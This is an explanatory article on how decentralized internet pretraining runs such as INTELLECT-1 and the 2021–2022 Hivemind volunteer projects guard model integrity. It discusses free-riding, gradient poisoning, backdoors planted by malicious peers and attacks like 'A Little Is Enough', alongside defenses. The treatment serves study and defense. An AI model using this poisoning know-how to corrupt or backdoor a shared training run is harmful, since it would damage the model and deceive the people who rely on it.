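# How open internet pretraining runs protected model integrity: INTELLECT-1, Psyche, Templar, Covenant-72B, Pluralis and others

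## How a model is trained by many parties, and what can go wrong

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage in building a language model. A training program feeds the model a very large body of text and has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word). The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the prediction error, or loss. Companies usually do this inside a data center, on thousands of GPUs connected by very fast cables. A few groups have done it over the ordinary internet instead, on machines that belong to many separate companies and volunteers. These runs are still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest used about a thousandth of the compute behind the biggest models of the time, though the compute used in decentralized runs was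 growing roughly twentyfold a year.

Each participant in such a run, called a peer, usually contributes one machine with one or more GPUs. Nobody else can see what happens inside that machine, but whatever it sends goes into the shared model. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) called this a major roadblock for volunteer computing because a single peer's wrong output, whether from a computing error or malice, can undo the whole group's progress.

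### Copies, local steps and averages

Most of the runs use data-parallel training. Every peer holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text. From its batch of text a peer computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. The peers average their gradients, each applies the same average to its own copy, and so the copies stay identical. (Pluralis and IOTA are exceptions, since they split the model itself between participants.)

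There are several ways to average the updates, a step called aggregation. In the simplest, a central machine called a parameter server collects every update and sends back the new model, but its traffic grows with the number of peers. Most systems use an all-reduce, in which the peers pass partial sums among themselves until they all have the average, and no peer has to send much more than a model's worth of data. In an all-gather, each peer receives every other peer's individual update, which takes more traffic.

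Internet connections are far too slow for an exchange after every batch. Epoch AI calculated that, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days and the whole training about 5,000 years.

The usual remedy is to communicate less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that several later runs used. One round of DiLoCo works as follows.

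1. Every peer starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Peer *i* trains alone for *H* steps, typically several hundred, on its own share of the text, and arrives at its own parameters, θᵢ.
3. It computes the difference Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This is its pseudo-gradient, the total change it proposes after all its local steps.
4. The peers average their pseudo-gradients, and a second, "outer" optimizer uses the average to update θ for the next round.

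The outer optimizer has momentum, so it carries part of the earlier averages into later rounds. With one local step per round and plain gradient descent as both the inner and outer optimizer, the procedure is ordinary data parallelism.

In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight workers and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02. A conventional data-parallel run with the same compute reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. Later results were less favorable. Epoch AI interprets them as showing that going from one node to eight hurts model performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

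Peers can also shrink each update before sending it. Quantization stores every number with fewer bits, so using 8 bits instead of the usual 32 cuts the traffic to a quarter. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. With error feedback, a peer records what it left out and adds it to later updates.

All this saves bandwidth but makes checking harder. A pseudo-gradient is a long list of numbers that doesn't show how the sender produced it. To confirm it by repeating the work, a checker has to repeat every local step. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run where that meant 100 steps and about 38 minutes on a machine with eight high-end GPUs.

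### Four kinds of trouble

In a crash fault, the mildest kind, a peer stops, disconnects or falls behind but sends nothing false. Ordinary averaging tolerates this well because the other peers can average whichever updates arrive. *DiLoCo* found in experiments that training was robust to workers dropping out temporarily. But when INTELLECT-1 lost 4 of its 12 nodes at once, its operators went back to a saved checkpoint.

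Free-riding is the attempt to collect the benefits of a run without doing the work. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, introduced the idea for cases where participants earn rewards or access to the finished model, which gives them a reason to make up updates. The simplest free-rider returns the model unchanged, which is a pseudo-gradient of zero. If 7 of 14 peers do this, the average shrinks by half but keeps the same direction. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, proved that training with such peers still converges, in expectation, to the model the honest participants would have produced alone. The random variation around that model grows with the share of the data that the free-riders claim to hold. The proof simplifies the loss to a quadratic near its minimum, so it suggests how a large language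 model would behave but doesn't guarantee it.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes more careful free-riders, who add noise to the model they return or submit the difference between two earlier versions of the shared model. In an open run, they can also copy someone else's update, or register twice and send the same update under both names. If updates are averaged, the model keeps improving despite a moderate amount of free-riding, but honest peers train more slowly and have to share the rewards. Filtering out outliers helps little because free-riders try not to disrupt training.

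Accidental corruption occurs when an honest peer sends wrong numbers. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) mentions bits that flip in memory or in transit, and faulty hardware and software bugs can also corrupt the numbers. Averaging mostly cancels small errors in random directions, but not large ones.

INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 peers at one time. Suppose 13 of them send updates of length 1, the normal length, and one sends an update of length 100. Averaging divides the sum of the updates by 14, so the outlier contributes 100/14, or about 7.1. The other 13 together contribute at most 13/14, or about 0.93, if they all point the same way. The shared model therefore moves about seven times the length of a normal update in a direction that one peer chose, and the outer momentum carries part of the error into the next rounds. A saboteur could do damage with a smaller update. If the honest peers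 agree perfectly, an update of length 27 in the opposite direction makes the average (13 − 27)/14 = −1, which moves the model a full step backward.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if a training run combines peers' updates using any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights, one peer that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector it likes. It does this by sending an update that cancels the others' contributions and adds its target. A "Byzantine" peer is one that may send anything, whether because it is faulty or hostile.

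Deliberate poisoning comes in two forms, and ordinary averaging protects against neither. An untargeted attack is meant to ruin the model or stall its training, and a rise in the loss often reveals it. A targeted attack installs a backdoor, a wrong behavior that appears only on certain inputs, so the loss curve may look normal. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. It also cites an experiment in which attackers who controlled 10% of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors.

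### What federated learning research offered

Federated learning trains one model across devices or institutions, such as phones and hospitals, that keep their data private. Its researchers therefore had to deal with untrustworthy participants early. Work is easier to check in open pretraining because the training text is usually public. A second party can test or repeat a peer's work, which nobody can do when the data is private photographs on a phone.

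**Admission control.** An organizer approves each participant, or at least ties each one to an identity that is hard to duplicate. This is the standard answer to a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, and *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) recommends registration in advance for that reason. This defense assumes that approved parties stay honest and that their machines work, since approval does not prevent hardware faults such as flipped bits.

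**Robust aggregation** replaces the average with a combining rule that limits the harm a minority of bad updates can do. There are four main rules.

- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter separately, the middle value among the updates.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed both this rule and the median.
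- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps a single update: the one with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbors. With *n* peers and *f* bad ones it requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, so 14 peers can include at most five bad ones.
- Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length and then averages. With a limit of one normal update, the outlier in the example above moves the model by 1/14 of a normal update and not by seven. Centered clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, measures the length from a reference point such as the previous round's result.

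All four methods assume that bad peers are a minority, and some of the proofs require a small one. The guarantee for centered clipping covers at most a tenth of the peers, which means one peer in a group of 14. The median and Krum also need honest updates to resemble each other, which is their main weakness. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on data in which some digits were much more common than others. Even with no attacker present, models trained with the median or Krum learned only the two most common digits, because both methods treated the gradients from the other digits as outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues warn of the same effect in language tasks, where much of what a model has to learn is rare.

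They also proved that a rule with no memory of earlier rounds can't stop an attacker who makes small pushes in the same direction every round, each hidden in the normal variation between peers. To fix this, they have each peer send a running average of its own gradients. The noise from honest peers then cancels over time and the steady push stands out, as long as the bad peers keep the same identities from round to round.

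MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that combines several updates instead of keeping one, had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues supplied it in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) points out that, in work on human preferences, honest disagreement and manipulation can produce gradients that no existing method can tell apart. This is less of a concern in pretraining when all peers draw from the same well-mixed text. A more practical obstacle is that these aggregation rules need the separate updates, or at least separate slices of them, and an ordinary all-reduce returns only sums.

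**Update validation.** Someone tests each update before or after it enters the model. In *Zeno*, the server measures the loss on a small sample of data, applies one peer's update on trial and measures the loss again. The peer's score is the fall in loss minus a penalty for the size of the update. The server then averages the best-scoring updates. This can work even when most peers are bad, so long as the server discards at least as many updates as there are bad ones. But the server must be honest, hold representative data and draw its sample after the updates arrive, so that nobody can tailor an update to the test. A backdoor that barely changes the average loss can still pass. In the other form of validation, recomputation, a checker repeats a randomly chosen peer's work and compares the results.

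**Redundancy** means that several peers do the same work and vote on the result. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) showed that exact recovery from *s* bad peers requires at least 2*s* + 1 copies of each piece of work. Protecting against one bad peer therefore triples the computation, so 14 peers would do the useful work of fewer than five. The final model is identical to the one an attack-free run would have produced. The scheme requires a known upper limit on the number of bad peers, and a simple vote also requires honest machines to return matching answers. Keeping spare peers to replace missing ones is a form of redundancy that takes less computation, but it helps only with crashes.

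**Reputation and stake.** A reputation system scores each peer across rounds and reduces the influence or pay of those that do badly. Stake is a deposit that a participant can lose for misconduct. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) use running scores for peers and deposits for the validators who score them. Such systems assume that past conduct predicts future conduct, that the scorers are honest and that an attacker cares about the money. They also react late. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one enormous update can disrupt the aggregate before the sender's score falls, so they also rescale every update to the same length.

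### Three questions for every run

The defenses depend on such different assumptions that a list of features is little help in judging how well a run was protected. Three questions are more useful.

In a whitelisted run, an organizer approves every participant, while a permissionless run is open to anyone with suitable equipment. This difference determines whether it is reasonable to assume an honest majority, because one person who can register freely may control many of the participant slots.

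Different checks on an update catch different problems. Checking that the file arrived on time and has the right format catches crashes and some bugs. Limiting the update's length stops the outlier in the worked example. Only testing the content, by measuring its effect on the loss or by repeating the work, can show whether the peer trained at all. A backdoor may pass even the loss test.

A training run open to anyone can still require participants to trust one party. Krum's proof assumes a reliable parameter server, and *Zeno* needs an honest one with good data. In an internet run, the equivalent may be the company that operates the coordinator (the program that tracks membership and starts each round) or the validator whose scores determine which updates count.

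## Volunteer runs of 2021 and 2022: account checks and a robust averaging protocol

Several years before INTELLECT-1, researchers from Yandex, HSE University in Moscow and Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and datasets) trained models with volunteers over ordinary internet connections. They ran two public projects and separately designed a protocol meant to let strangers train together safely. The models were tiny by later standards. In an interview for BigDATAwire's *An All-Volunteer Deep Learning Army* (2021), Max Ryabinin of Yandex, who led the first project, put the practical limit at about a billion parameters.

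### sahajBERT: a list of approved accounts

For *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 outside collaborators to pretrain sahajBERT, a Bengali language model trained to fill in masked words. The volunteers used 91 devices, with 15 to 35 usually active at once, and the organizers added 16 cheap cloud GPUs. After eight days, the 17-million-parameter model came close to a much larger multilingual model on one Bengali benchmark and beat it on another.

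Each device computed gradients at its own pace until the group had processed 4,096 examples in total. The devices then averaged their gradients and took one step together, without the long solo phases of DiLoCo.

Volunteers gave the organizers their Hugging Face usernames, and moderators added them to an allowlist. To join, a volunteer's machine contacted a central server, which confirmed the account with Hugging Face, looked up the username on the allowlist and issued a temporary pass signed with the server's private key. The machine then signed every request it sent and attached its pass, the recipient's public key, the time and a single-use random number. The recipient rejected any request that was expired, altered, repeated or meant for someone else.

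These checks verified who had sent a gradient and that nobody had changed it in transit, but not whether it was correct. An approved volunteer could have signed a list of random numbers, and the other peers would have averaged it in.

In an ordinary all-reduce, one lost connection can spoil the whole averaging round, so Diskin and colleagues designed a version in which peers average in small groups and then regroup. With groups of eight, 64 peers reach the exact overall average after two rounds, and a dropout affects only its own group. They expected this to matter with several hundred volunteers, when most rounds would include at least one peer with network trouble. In their experiments, the collaborations were small and serious network failures were very rare, so averaging across the whole collaboration at once always worked best. A peer that missed a step detected that it was behind and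 downloaded the current parameters from another peer.

The most serious fault the organizers describe was accidental. For a larger model, sahajBERT-XL, 14 volunteers combined GPUs with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The GPUs and TPUs used different 16-bit number formats, and the model diverged every time. The organizers fixed this by switching the TPUs to 32-bit numbers, and the volunteers finished the 72.5-million-parameter model in 22 days.

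### Training Transformers Together: one defense on, two on offer

*Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022) describes the second project, a live demonstration at the NeurIPS 2021 conference. The model generated images from captions. It used as much computation as a 1.1-billion-parameter model, but many of its layers shared weights, which cut the number of parameters to about an eighth. Besides the organizers, 37 volunteers contributed for at least ten minutes each. The run lasted two and a half months and completed about 80% of its planned schedule.

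Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious participant could influence the outcome by sending wrong numbers. They recommend authenticating participants, using an aggregation rule that resists outliers, or both. According to the demonstration's website, Training Transformers Together, moderators can screen people for an allowlist. If someone sends invalid gradients and the model diverges, moderators can remove that person and go back to a checkpoint from before the attack. Centered clipping is another option, but the website calls it insufficient on its own because it assumes that a trusted server does the clipping. In this run, any volunteer's machine could average part of the gradient, so the website refers readers to the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues.

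Of these measures, the public run used account checks, though looser ones than sahajBERT's. Anyone with a Hugging Face account could log in and join the project's organization through an invite link on the public website, and the organizers could ban accounts afterwards. For training, Borzunov and colleagues followed the sahajBERT procedure with 8-bit compression, and they do not mention clipping or recomputation as part of it.

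The organizers also saved checkpoints they could roll back to, although they don't report needing to. A rollback depends on somebody noticing the damage, so it would help against a diverging model but probably not against a backdoor. Most of the errors volunteers saw came from other peers disconnecting abruptly, and training continued afterward.

### How the robust protocol works

Gorbunov, Borzunov, Diskin and Ryabinin designed their protocol, Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce, to work without a trusted server. It assumes that every peer can read all the training data and that peers exchange gradients at every step. With *n* peers, one step goes as follows.

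1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines, so anyone can repeat the work later.
2. It cuts the gradient into *n* parts and broadcasts a hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and it commits the peer to what it computed.
3. It sends the first part to peer 1, the second to peer 2 and so on. Peer *j* now has everyone's version of part *j*. It combines them with a clipped mean, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
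4. The peers draw a random number together. Each broadcasts the hash of a secret random string and reveals the string only when all the hashes are in. The combined strings give a number that no peer could predict or choose.
5. The peers use this number to test the clipped means, in a way explained below.
6. The same number selects one or more validators. Instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step, a validator recomputes the gradient of another randomly chosen peer and compares the hashes.
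7. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the peers repeat the disputed computation. They ban the accused peer if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

The clipped mean in the third step is the value *x* that satisfies

Σᵢ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0,

where gᵢ is the version from peer *i* and τ is the clipping limit. A version within distance τ of *x* counts in full. One that lies farther away pulls in its own direction, but only with strength τ. The peer finds *x* by starting from a guess and repeatedly moving it by the average of the clipped differences. A very large τ gives the ordinary mean and a very small one approaches the geometric median.

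Suppose three honest peers each send the number 1, an attacker sends 100, and τ is 1. The ordinary mean is 25.75, but the clipped mean is about 1.33. At that value, each honest peer pulls the mean down by a third and the attacker's upward pull is clipped to 1, so the pulls cancel. The result is the same if the attacker sends a million.

A dishonest peer could also return a false clipped mean for the part it aggregates. Checking the equation directly would mean sending every version of every part to everyone, so the peers use the random number to generate a random direction and check the equation only along that. For each part, every peer broadcasts a single number, the component of its own clipped difference along that direction. These numbers add up to zero if the result is correct. In the example, a false result of 2 would give differences of −1, −1, −1 and +1, which sum to −2. The aggregating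 peer has to commit to its result before it learns the direction, so it can't choose an error at right angles to that direction, which the check would miss. Accomplices could broadcast false numbers to bring the sum to zero, but a validator who checks one of them will detect this.

Some cheating is visible only to the victim, such as when a peer fails to send data to one other peer. In such cases, any peer can have another removed if it leaves too. If attackers are a minority, using this rule against honest peers makes them an even smaller minority.

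Clipping limits the damage from any single step, and the random checks limit how many steps an attacker gets. Together they counter the small, repeated pushes that defeat aggregation rules that ignore earlier steps. Because validators compare the gradient itself and not its effect on the loss, the checks can also expose a peer planting a backdoor through its gradients. The extra communication grows with the square of the number of peers but not with the size of the model, so it is relatively small for large models.

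The basic protocol starts with a fixed list of peers. Gorbunov and colleagues added a probation scheme for newcomers, which they call a heuristic because their convergence proofs don't cover it. A newcomer computes gradients and validators check them, but the group leaves them out of the average until the newcomer has passed a set number of checks. One failure means a ban. If probation takes ten checks and an attacker splits one GPU's time equally between two identities, each identity has about one chance in a thousand of passing. The attacker would do better to use the GPU honestly for one identity. A banned attacker can come back under a new name, but has to compute honest gradients through another probation before the group includes them in the average.

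### Seven attackers among sixteen peers

In the first experiments, 16 peers, 7 of them attackers, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The attackers behaved well for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. In the crude attacks, they reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 1,000, or sent huge vectors in one random direction. In others, they trained on false labels, sent gradients that were 1,000 steps old, or sent the honest peers' average multiplied by a small negative number. In the subtlest attack, "A Little Is Enough", they coordinated shifts that stayed within the normal spread of the gradients.

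The honest peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. With one validator per step and a uniform draw, the chance that an honest validator checks an attacker in the first step of an attack is 9/16 × 7/15, or about one in four. With tight clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators. The trusted-server methods that Gorbunov and colleagues tested for comparison, including the original centered clipping, failed against most attacks. With no attackers present, tight clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6% and looser clipping raised it by 0.1%.

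Next they pretrained ALBERT-large, the architecture behind sahajBERT, on English text using 16 cloud machines. Again 7 were attackers, and each step had one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered in much less time than training from scratch to the same loss would have taken. Without attacks, the loss was at most 1.3% higher than with an ordinary all-reduce.

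In the largest test, 31 of 64 machines were attackers and there were four validators. The honest peers banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its original curve after about 150 steps. Because the test was expensive, it covered only two attacks, with one run each. For the language-model experiments, Gorbunov and colleagues also left out "A Little Is Enough", the attack that had required a second validator, because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step, which is hard to do efficiently on real machines.

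Clipping and validation together added roughly 10% overhead at most. A full training step with 16 machines took 28.56 seconds. Clipping on a CPU added less than 3% to that in normal conditions and less than 4% during an attack, and on a GPU it took under a tenth of a second. Validation added more overhead, because one validator among 16 peers uses a sixteenth of the group's computing power, or about 6%.

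### Why the protocol stayed on paper

These results depend on conditions that open runs rarely meet, and the hardest to meet is reproducible gradients. A hash changes completely if a single bit of the data changes, and different GPU models can round the same calculation differently, so an honest peer could fail an honest validator's check. The ALBERT machines all had the same type of GPU, but the sahajBERT volunteers used whatever hardware they had. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports exact replication across three GPU types, but only for models of at most 117 million parameters. The same problem comes up again with Psyche.

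The protocol also needs an honest majority. In the fixed group, fewer than half the peers can be attackers. With open registration, the attackers' share of total computing power must stay below a threshold slightly under half, because a dishonest validator can skip its checks and spend the time supporting another identity. The probation scheme works only if each new identity requires real computation, so peers must not be able to copy or reuse gradients.

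Later runs moved further from these conditions when they adopted DiLoCo. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, a validator repeats one gradient computation from parameters that every peer has. To check a pseudo-gradient, it would have to repeat all of the other peer's local steps and would need the starting state of that peer's inner optimizer.

No later large run appears to have documented using the protocol, but later work did build on Hivemind, the software library behind both volunteer runs. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) notes that Petals, a system for running large models jointly, is based on it. The paper also describes Hivemind as fault tolerant but without any incentive to participate. The lack of payment helped security in one way, because a volunteer has little to gain from faking work beyond a place on the leaderboard.

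INTELLECT-1 still relied on approved contributors and tolerated dropouts. It did not need group averaging because its few peers fitted into a single ring. Its co-authors included Ryabinin, who had helped design the robust protocol and was by then at Together AI. The peers nevertheless combined their pseudo-gradients with a plain average, as Jaghouar and colleagues describe.

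## INTELLECT-1: approved contributors, a private network and crash recovery

In 2021 Ryabinin put the practical limit for volunteer training at about a billion parameters. Three years later Prime Intellect, a company that runs a marketplace for rented GPUs, organized the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter language model with the architecture of Meta's Llama 3. Contributors trained it on a trillion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics over 42 days, from October 10 to November 22, 2024.

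Thirty contributors supplied the computing power. The run began with 4 peers and grew to as many as 14 at a time. Each peer was a machine with eight H100s, which are high-end Nvidia GPUs for data centers. The machines were in up to eight data centers across five countries and three continents. Atkins, Goddard and colleagues (2024) report in *Arcee AI's Role in the INTELLECT-1 Open Source Revolution* that their company contributed 8,200 GPU hours, about 42 days of work for one eight-GPU machine.

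The peers followed DiLoCo, training alone for 100 steps and then averaging their pseudo-gradients in an all-reduce. Prime Intellect wrote software for this called PRIME. Almost all of PRIME's protections deal with crash faults. The run relied on the company's control over who could join to guard against false updates.

### Who could contribute

Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute computing power. But in *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call the run permissioned and its contributors whitelisted. They had an interest in the distinction, since open admission is the main selling point of their own run, but Prime Intellect's instructions mostly support their description.

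According to the announcement, people could contribute "through our platform" and would later be able to use their own hardware more easily. Under Prime Intellect's joining instructions, *Rent & Contribute Compute*, a contributor chose the INTELLECT-1 software image from a list, rented a machine with eight H100s and waited for the installation to finish. The machine then joined the run and appeared on a public dashboard. For people who wanted to connect their own machines, the instructions offered only a sign-up for updates and the words "coming soon". Tom's Guide's launch report, *Is this the future of AI?*, also describes renting GPUs selected by Prime Intellect, at about $20 an hour, as the only way to join.

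So the company approved machines and software more than people. Neither the announcement nor the instructions mention an application or an identity check, whereas sahajBERT's moderators had at least added each username to a list. Jaghouar and colleagues thank companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI in their acknowledgments, but most of the contributors they name appear only under usernames such as kiteman and hecataeus. The run was "whitelisted" in that nobody could enter except through the organizer's platform, but the word shouldn't suggest that the organizer knew and had vetted all thirty contributors.

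This arrangement gave every rented machine the same software and the same type of GPU, which avoids the kind of mismatch that made sahajBERT-XL diverge. It also removed most of the motive for free-riding, because contributors paid for the GPU time whether or not their machines did anything useful.

With plain averaging, a single sabotaged machine is enough to corrupt the model. If $20 an hour was the price of a whole eight-GPU machine, a 38-minute round of training on it cost about $13. The saboteur would have needed to get into the rented machine and change its software, and Prime Intellect describes no check that a peer was still running the original software. The company could presumably have shut down a machine on its own platform, but only after someone had worked out which one was sending the bad updates.

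### The private network

All the peers belonged to one virtual private network (VPN), which lets computers in different places communicate as if they were on the same private network. Prime Intellect used a commercial service called Tailscale. It used a VPN mainly because Gloo, the library that carried data between the machines, requires every participant to be reachable at a private network address. According to the launch announcement, the VPN could also route around the slow or unstable connections that some providers' machines had over public addresses.

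The VPN also encrypted the traffic, so outsiders could not read the updates or alter them on the way. Nor could they simply connect to a peer and pose as a member of the group. These protections did for the whole network roughly what sahajBERT's signed requests did for each message. But they did not protect against false updates from members, which the VPN would encrypt and deliver intact.

PRIME's all-reduce sends data around a ring, so the slowest link limits the speed of the whole operation. Links between the machines ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. At one byte per parameter, each peer in a ring of 14 sends about 18.6 gigabytes per all-reduce. That takes about 37 seconds at the higher speed and 5 minutes at the lower.

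In the first few days of the run, the operators found that a fast connection could suddenly become slow for no apparent reason. A ring that had been a good choice in the morning might be a bad one by the afternoon, and a departing peer could also break up a fast ring. They dealt with this by running a background process that kept measuring the bandwidth between every pair of peers. It then looked for the ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible, a variation on the traveling salesperson problem:

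max over rings *C* of ( min over links (*u*, *v*) in *C* of *w*(*u*, *v*) ),

where *w*(*u*, *v*) is the measured bandwidth between peers *u* and *v*. The peers used the resulting order for the next all-reduce.

Distance still made a large difference. The measurements below are from Jaghouar and colleagues. Compute utilization is the share of time that peers spent training rather than communicating. The last column gives the calculations the GPUs did for the model as a percentage of their theoretical maximum. Without communication between machines, that figure was 43.3%.

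| Location of peers | Median all-reduce | Compute utilization | Share of theoretical GPU speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The utilization figures follow from the times. A round of local training took 38 minutes, or 2,280 seconds, wherever the peers were, so a 469-second all-reduce gives a utilization of 2,280 / (2,280 + 469), or about 83%. The figures cover only normal rounds, without the pauses for newcomers. In its launch announcement, Prime Intellect had promised 98%, with an all-reduce of less than a minute. Its *INTELLECT-1 Release*, the post that accompanied the finished model, gives the lower figures for all three regions, but Atkins and colleagues mention only the 96% achieved inside the United States.

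Over the global network, some all-reduces took twice as long as the median, and the times varied much more than they did within the United States.

Part of this delay came from the VPN, Tailscale, which was faster than ordinary internet routing in some tests and clearly slower in others. Overall, Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that it had become a bottleneck compared with normal connections, particularly between continents. They don't give the two speeds side by side, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap between 96% and 83% came from the VPN and how much came from distance.

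Prime Intellect recommended a library that works over public addresses, as Hivemind does, and started writing one. It announced the library in May 2025 as PCCL, the Prime Collective Communications Library. The discussion of bandwidth doesn't mention that dropping the VPN would also remove its encryption and closed membership. The new library, or something around it, would have to supply both.

### Heartbeats, "deathrattles" and retries

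A machine that stops responding during an all-reduce can leave all the others waiting. Standard training software for data centers crashes when the number of machines changes, and someone has to restart the whole job. PRIME's main contribution was to let machines join and leave while training continued.

Each peer ran a small separate process that sent a heartbeat signal to a central data store every 2 seconds. If 6 seconds passed without one, the system removed the peer from the group. A peer that was leaving on purpose sent a final message, which the developers named a "deathrattle", so that the others could drop it without waiting for the timeout. A crashing peer also tried to send one, but if it crashed too abruptly, the system removed it after the timeout.

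When a peer failed during an all-reduce, the others retried the operation without it. The group lost that peer's last 38 minutes of work, but the model was otherwise unharmed.

These checks show only that a machine is switched on and connected. The heartbeat came from a separate process and contained no evidence of training, so a peer that sent random numbers instead of training results could still have passed every heartbeat check.

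The retries had a weakness that came from an attempt to save time. The model was too large to fit comfortably on one GPU, so each machine split it across its GPUs. GPUs on different machines that held the same part formed a process group, and during an all-reduce they exchanged data only with each other. Using separate groups opened several connections between each pair of machines at once, which made transfers up to eight times as fast between some pairs. Each group also tracked its members in its own data store.

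Problems arose when a failure affected some of the groups but not others. One group might detect that a machine was gone and restart with 13 members while another was still waiting for 14. Processes on the same machine then had conflicting records of who was in the run, and their timeouts no longer lined up. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the result as undefined behavior, meaning the software might do anything, and warn that one misalignment could lead to a cascade of others. They chose the timeouts by trial and error and still considered the problem unsolved at the end of the run. They don't report how often it occurred or whether it ever damaged the model.

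This matters for integrity as well as speed. If groups complete a round with different members, different parts of the model come from different sets of peers. That is probably harmless if it happens once and all the peers are honest. But copies of the model can also drift apart this way without anyone sending false data, and Jaghouar and colleagues mention no routine comparison of the copies that would have revealed it.

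Losing one peer at a time caused few problems. In the most serious incident in the report, 4 of the 12 peers were lost at once. The group lost a third of its work for that round, and training became so unstable that the operators chose to return to a saved checkpoint. Jaghouar and colleagues call such large failures rare in practice. They don't say what caused this one or how much training the peers had to repeat.

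The peers had checkpoints to return to because PRIME could save one while barely interrupting training. Writing a checkpoint directly to disk had taken up to 20 minutes on machines the company tested before the launch, so PRIME wrote each one to the machine's memory first and let training resume. Two background processes then copied it to disk and uploaded it to remote storage.

### Pausing everyone for a newcomer

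A new peer needs the current model and the state of the optimizers before it can help. In PRIME, it downloaded both from a peer already in the run. Each peer kept its latest checkpoint in memory and made it available through a small web server, so newcomers didn't depend on one central storage site.

At launch, Prime Intellect planned to add newcomers without stopping the others. A newcomer would download the model while the others trained, skip the rest of that round's local steps and join the next all-reduce with a pseudo-gradient of zero. A single zero among 14 updates does almost no harm, and the newcomer would train normally from the following round.

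(It is also exactly what the simplest kind of free-rider submits. A system that accepts zeros from newcomers has to remember who is new if it wants to catch peers that send nothing else. PRIME had no reason to care about this, since contributors weren't earning anything.)

The method worked and training remained stable, but the operators noticed small spikes in the loss during a new peer's first steps. As a precaution, they switched to a blocking method, in which every active peer stopped while the new one downloaded the checkpoint. All the copies then started the next round from the same point. A transfer took 30 to 60 minutes, and new peers arrived only every few days, so the operators considered the lost time acceptable. With hundreds of volunteers coming and going, as Diskin and colleagues had imagined, the same policy would have stopped training for much of the day.

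Pausing kept a newcomer from starting slightly out of step, but it didn't protect against a faulty checkpoint. The newcomer relied on whichever peer sent the checkpoint, and the report mentions no checksum or second copy to compare it with. A faulty checkpoint would have left the newcomer training a different model from everyone else's and sending in pseudo-gradients computed from the wrong starting point. In Prime Intellect's next run, each machine compared a checksum of the model it had downloaded with a reference value from the company's servers.

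### No test of the updates

None of these mechanisms checks the content of a peer's update. Jaghouar and colleagues do not describe testing updates on sample text, recomputing a peer's work, combining updates with a median or trimmed mean, or limiting an update's length.

The design would have made such tests difficult to add. An all-reduce returns only sums, so no machine held all 14 updates separately to compare them. The machines also cost money, and any GPU assigned to repeat a peer's work would have been unavailable for training.

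According to the report, PRIME clips extreme values in each update at six standard deviations, a limit calculated from the sender's own numbers. This has little in common with the clipping used in robust aggregation to protect against bad peers, where the limit comes from outside the update, for example from the previous round's result.

The clipping happens during quantization, which reduces each number from 32 bits to 8. For each tensor, a block of numbers such as the weights of one layer, the sender computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. It divides the range from μ − 6σ to μ + 6σ into 256 equal buckets and replaces each number with the label of its bucket. It clips numbers outside the range by putting them in the nearest end bucket. The receiver then uses a table to replace each label with the average value in that bucket.

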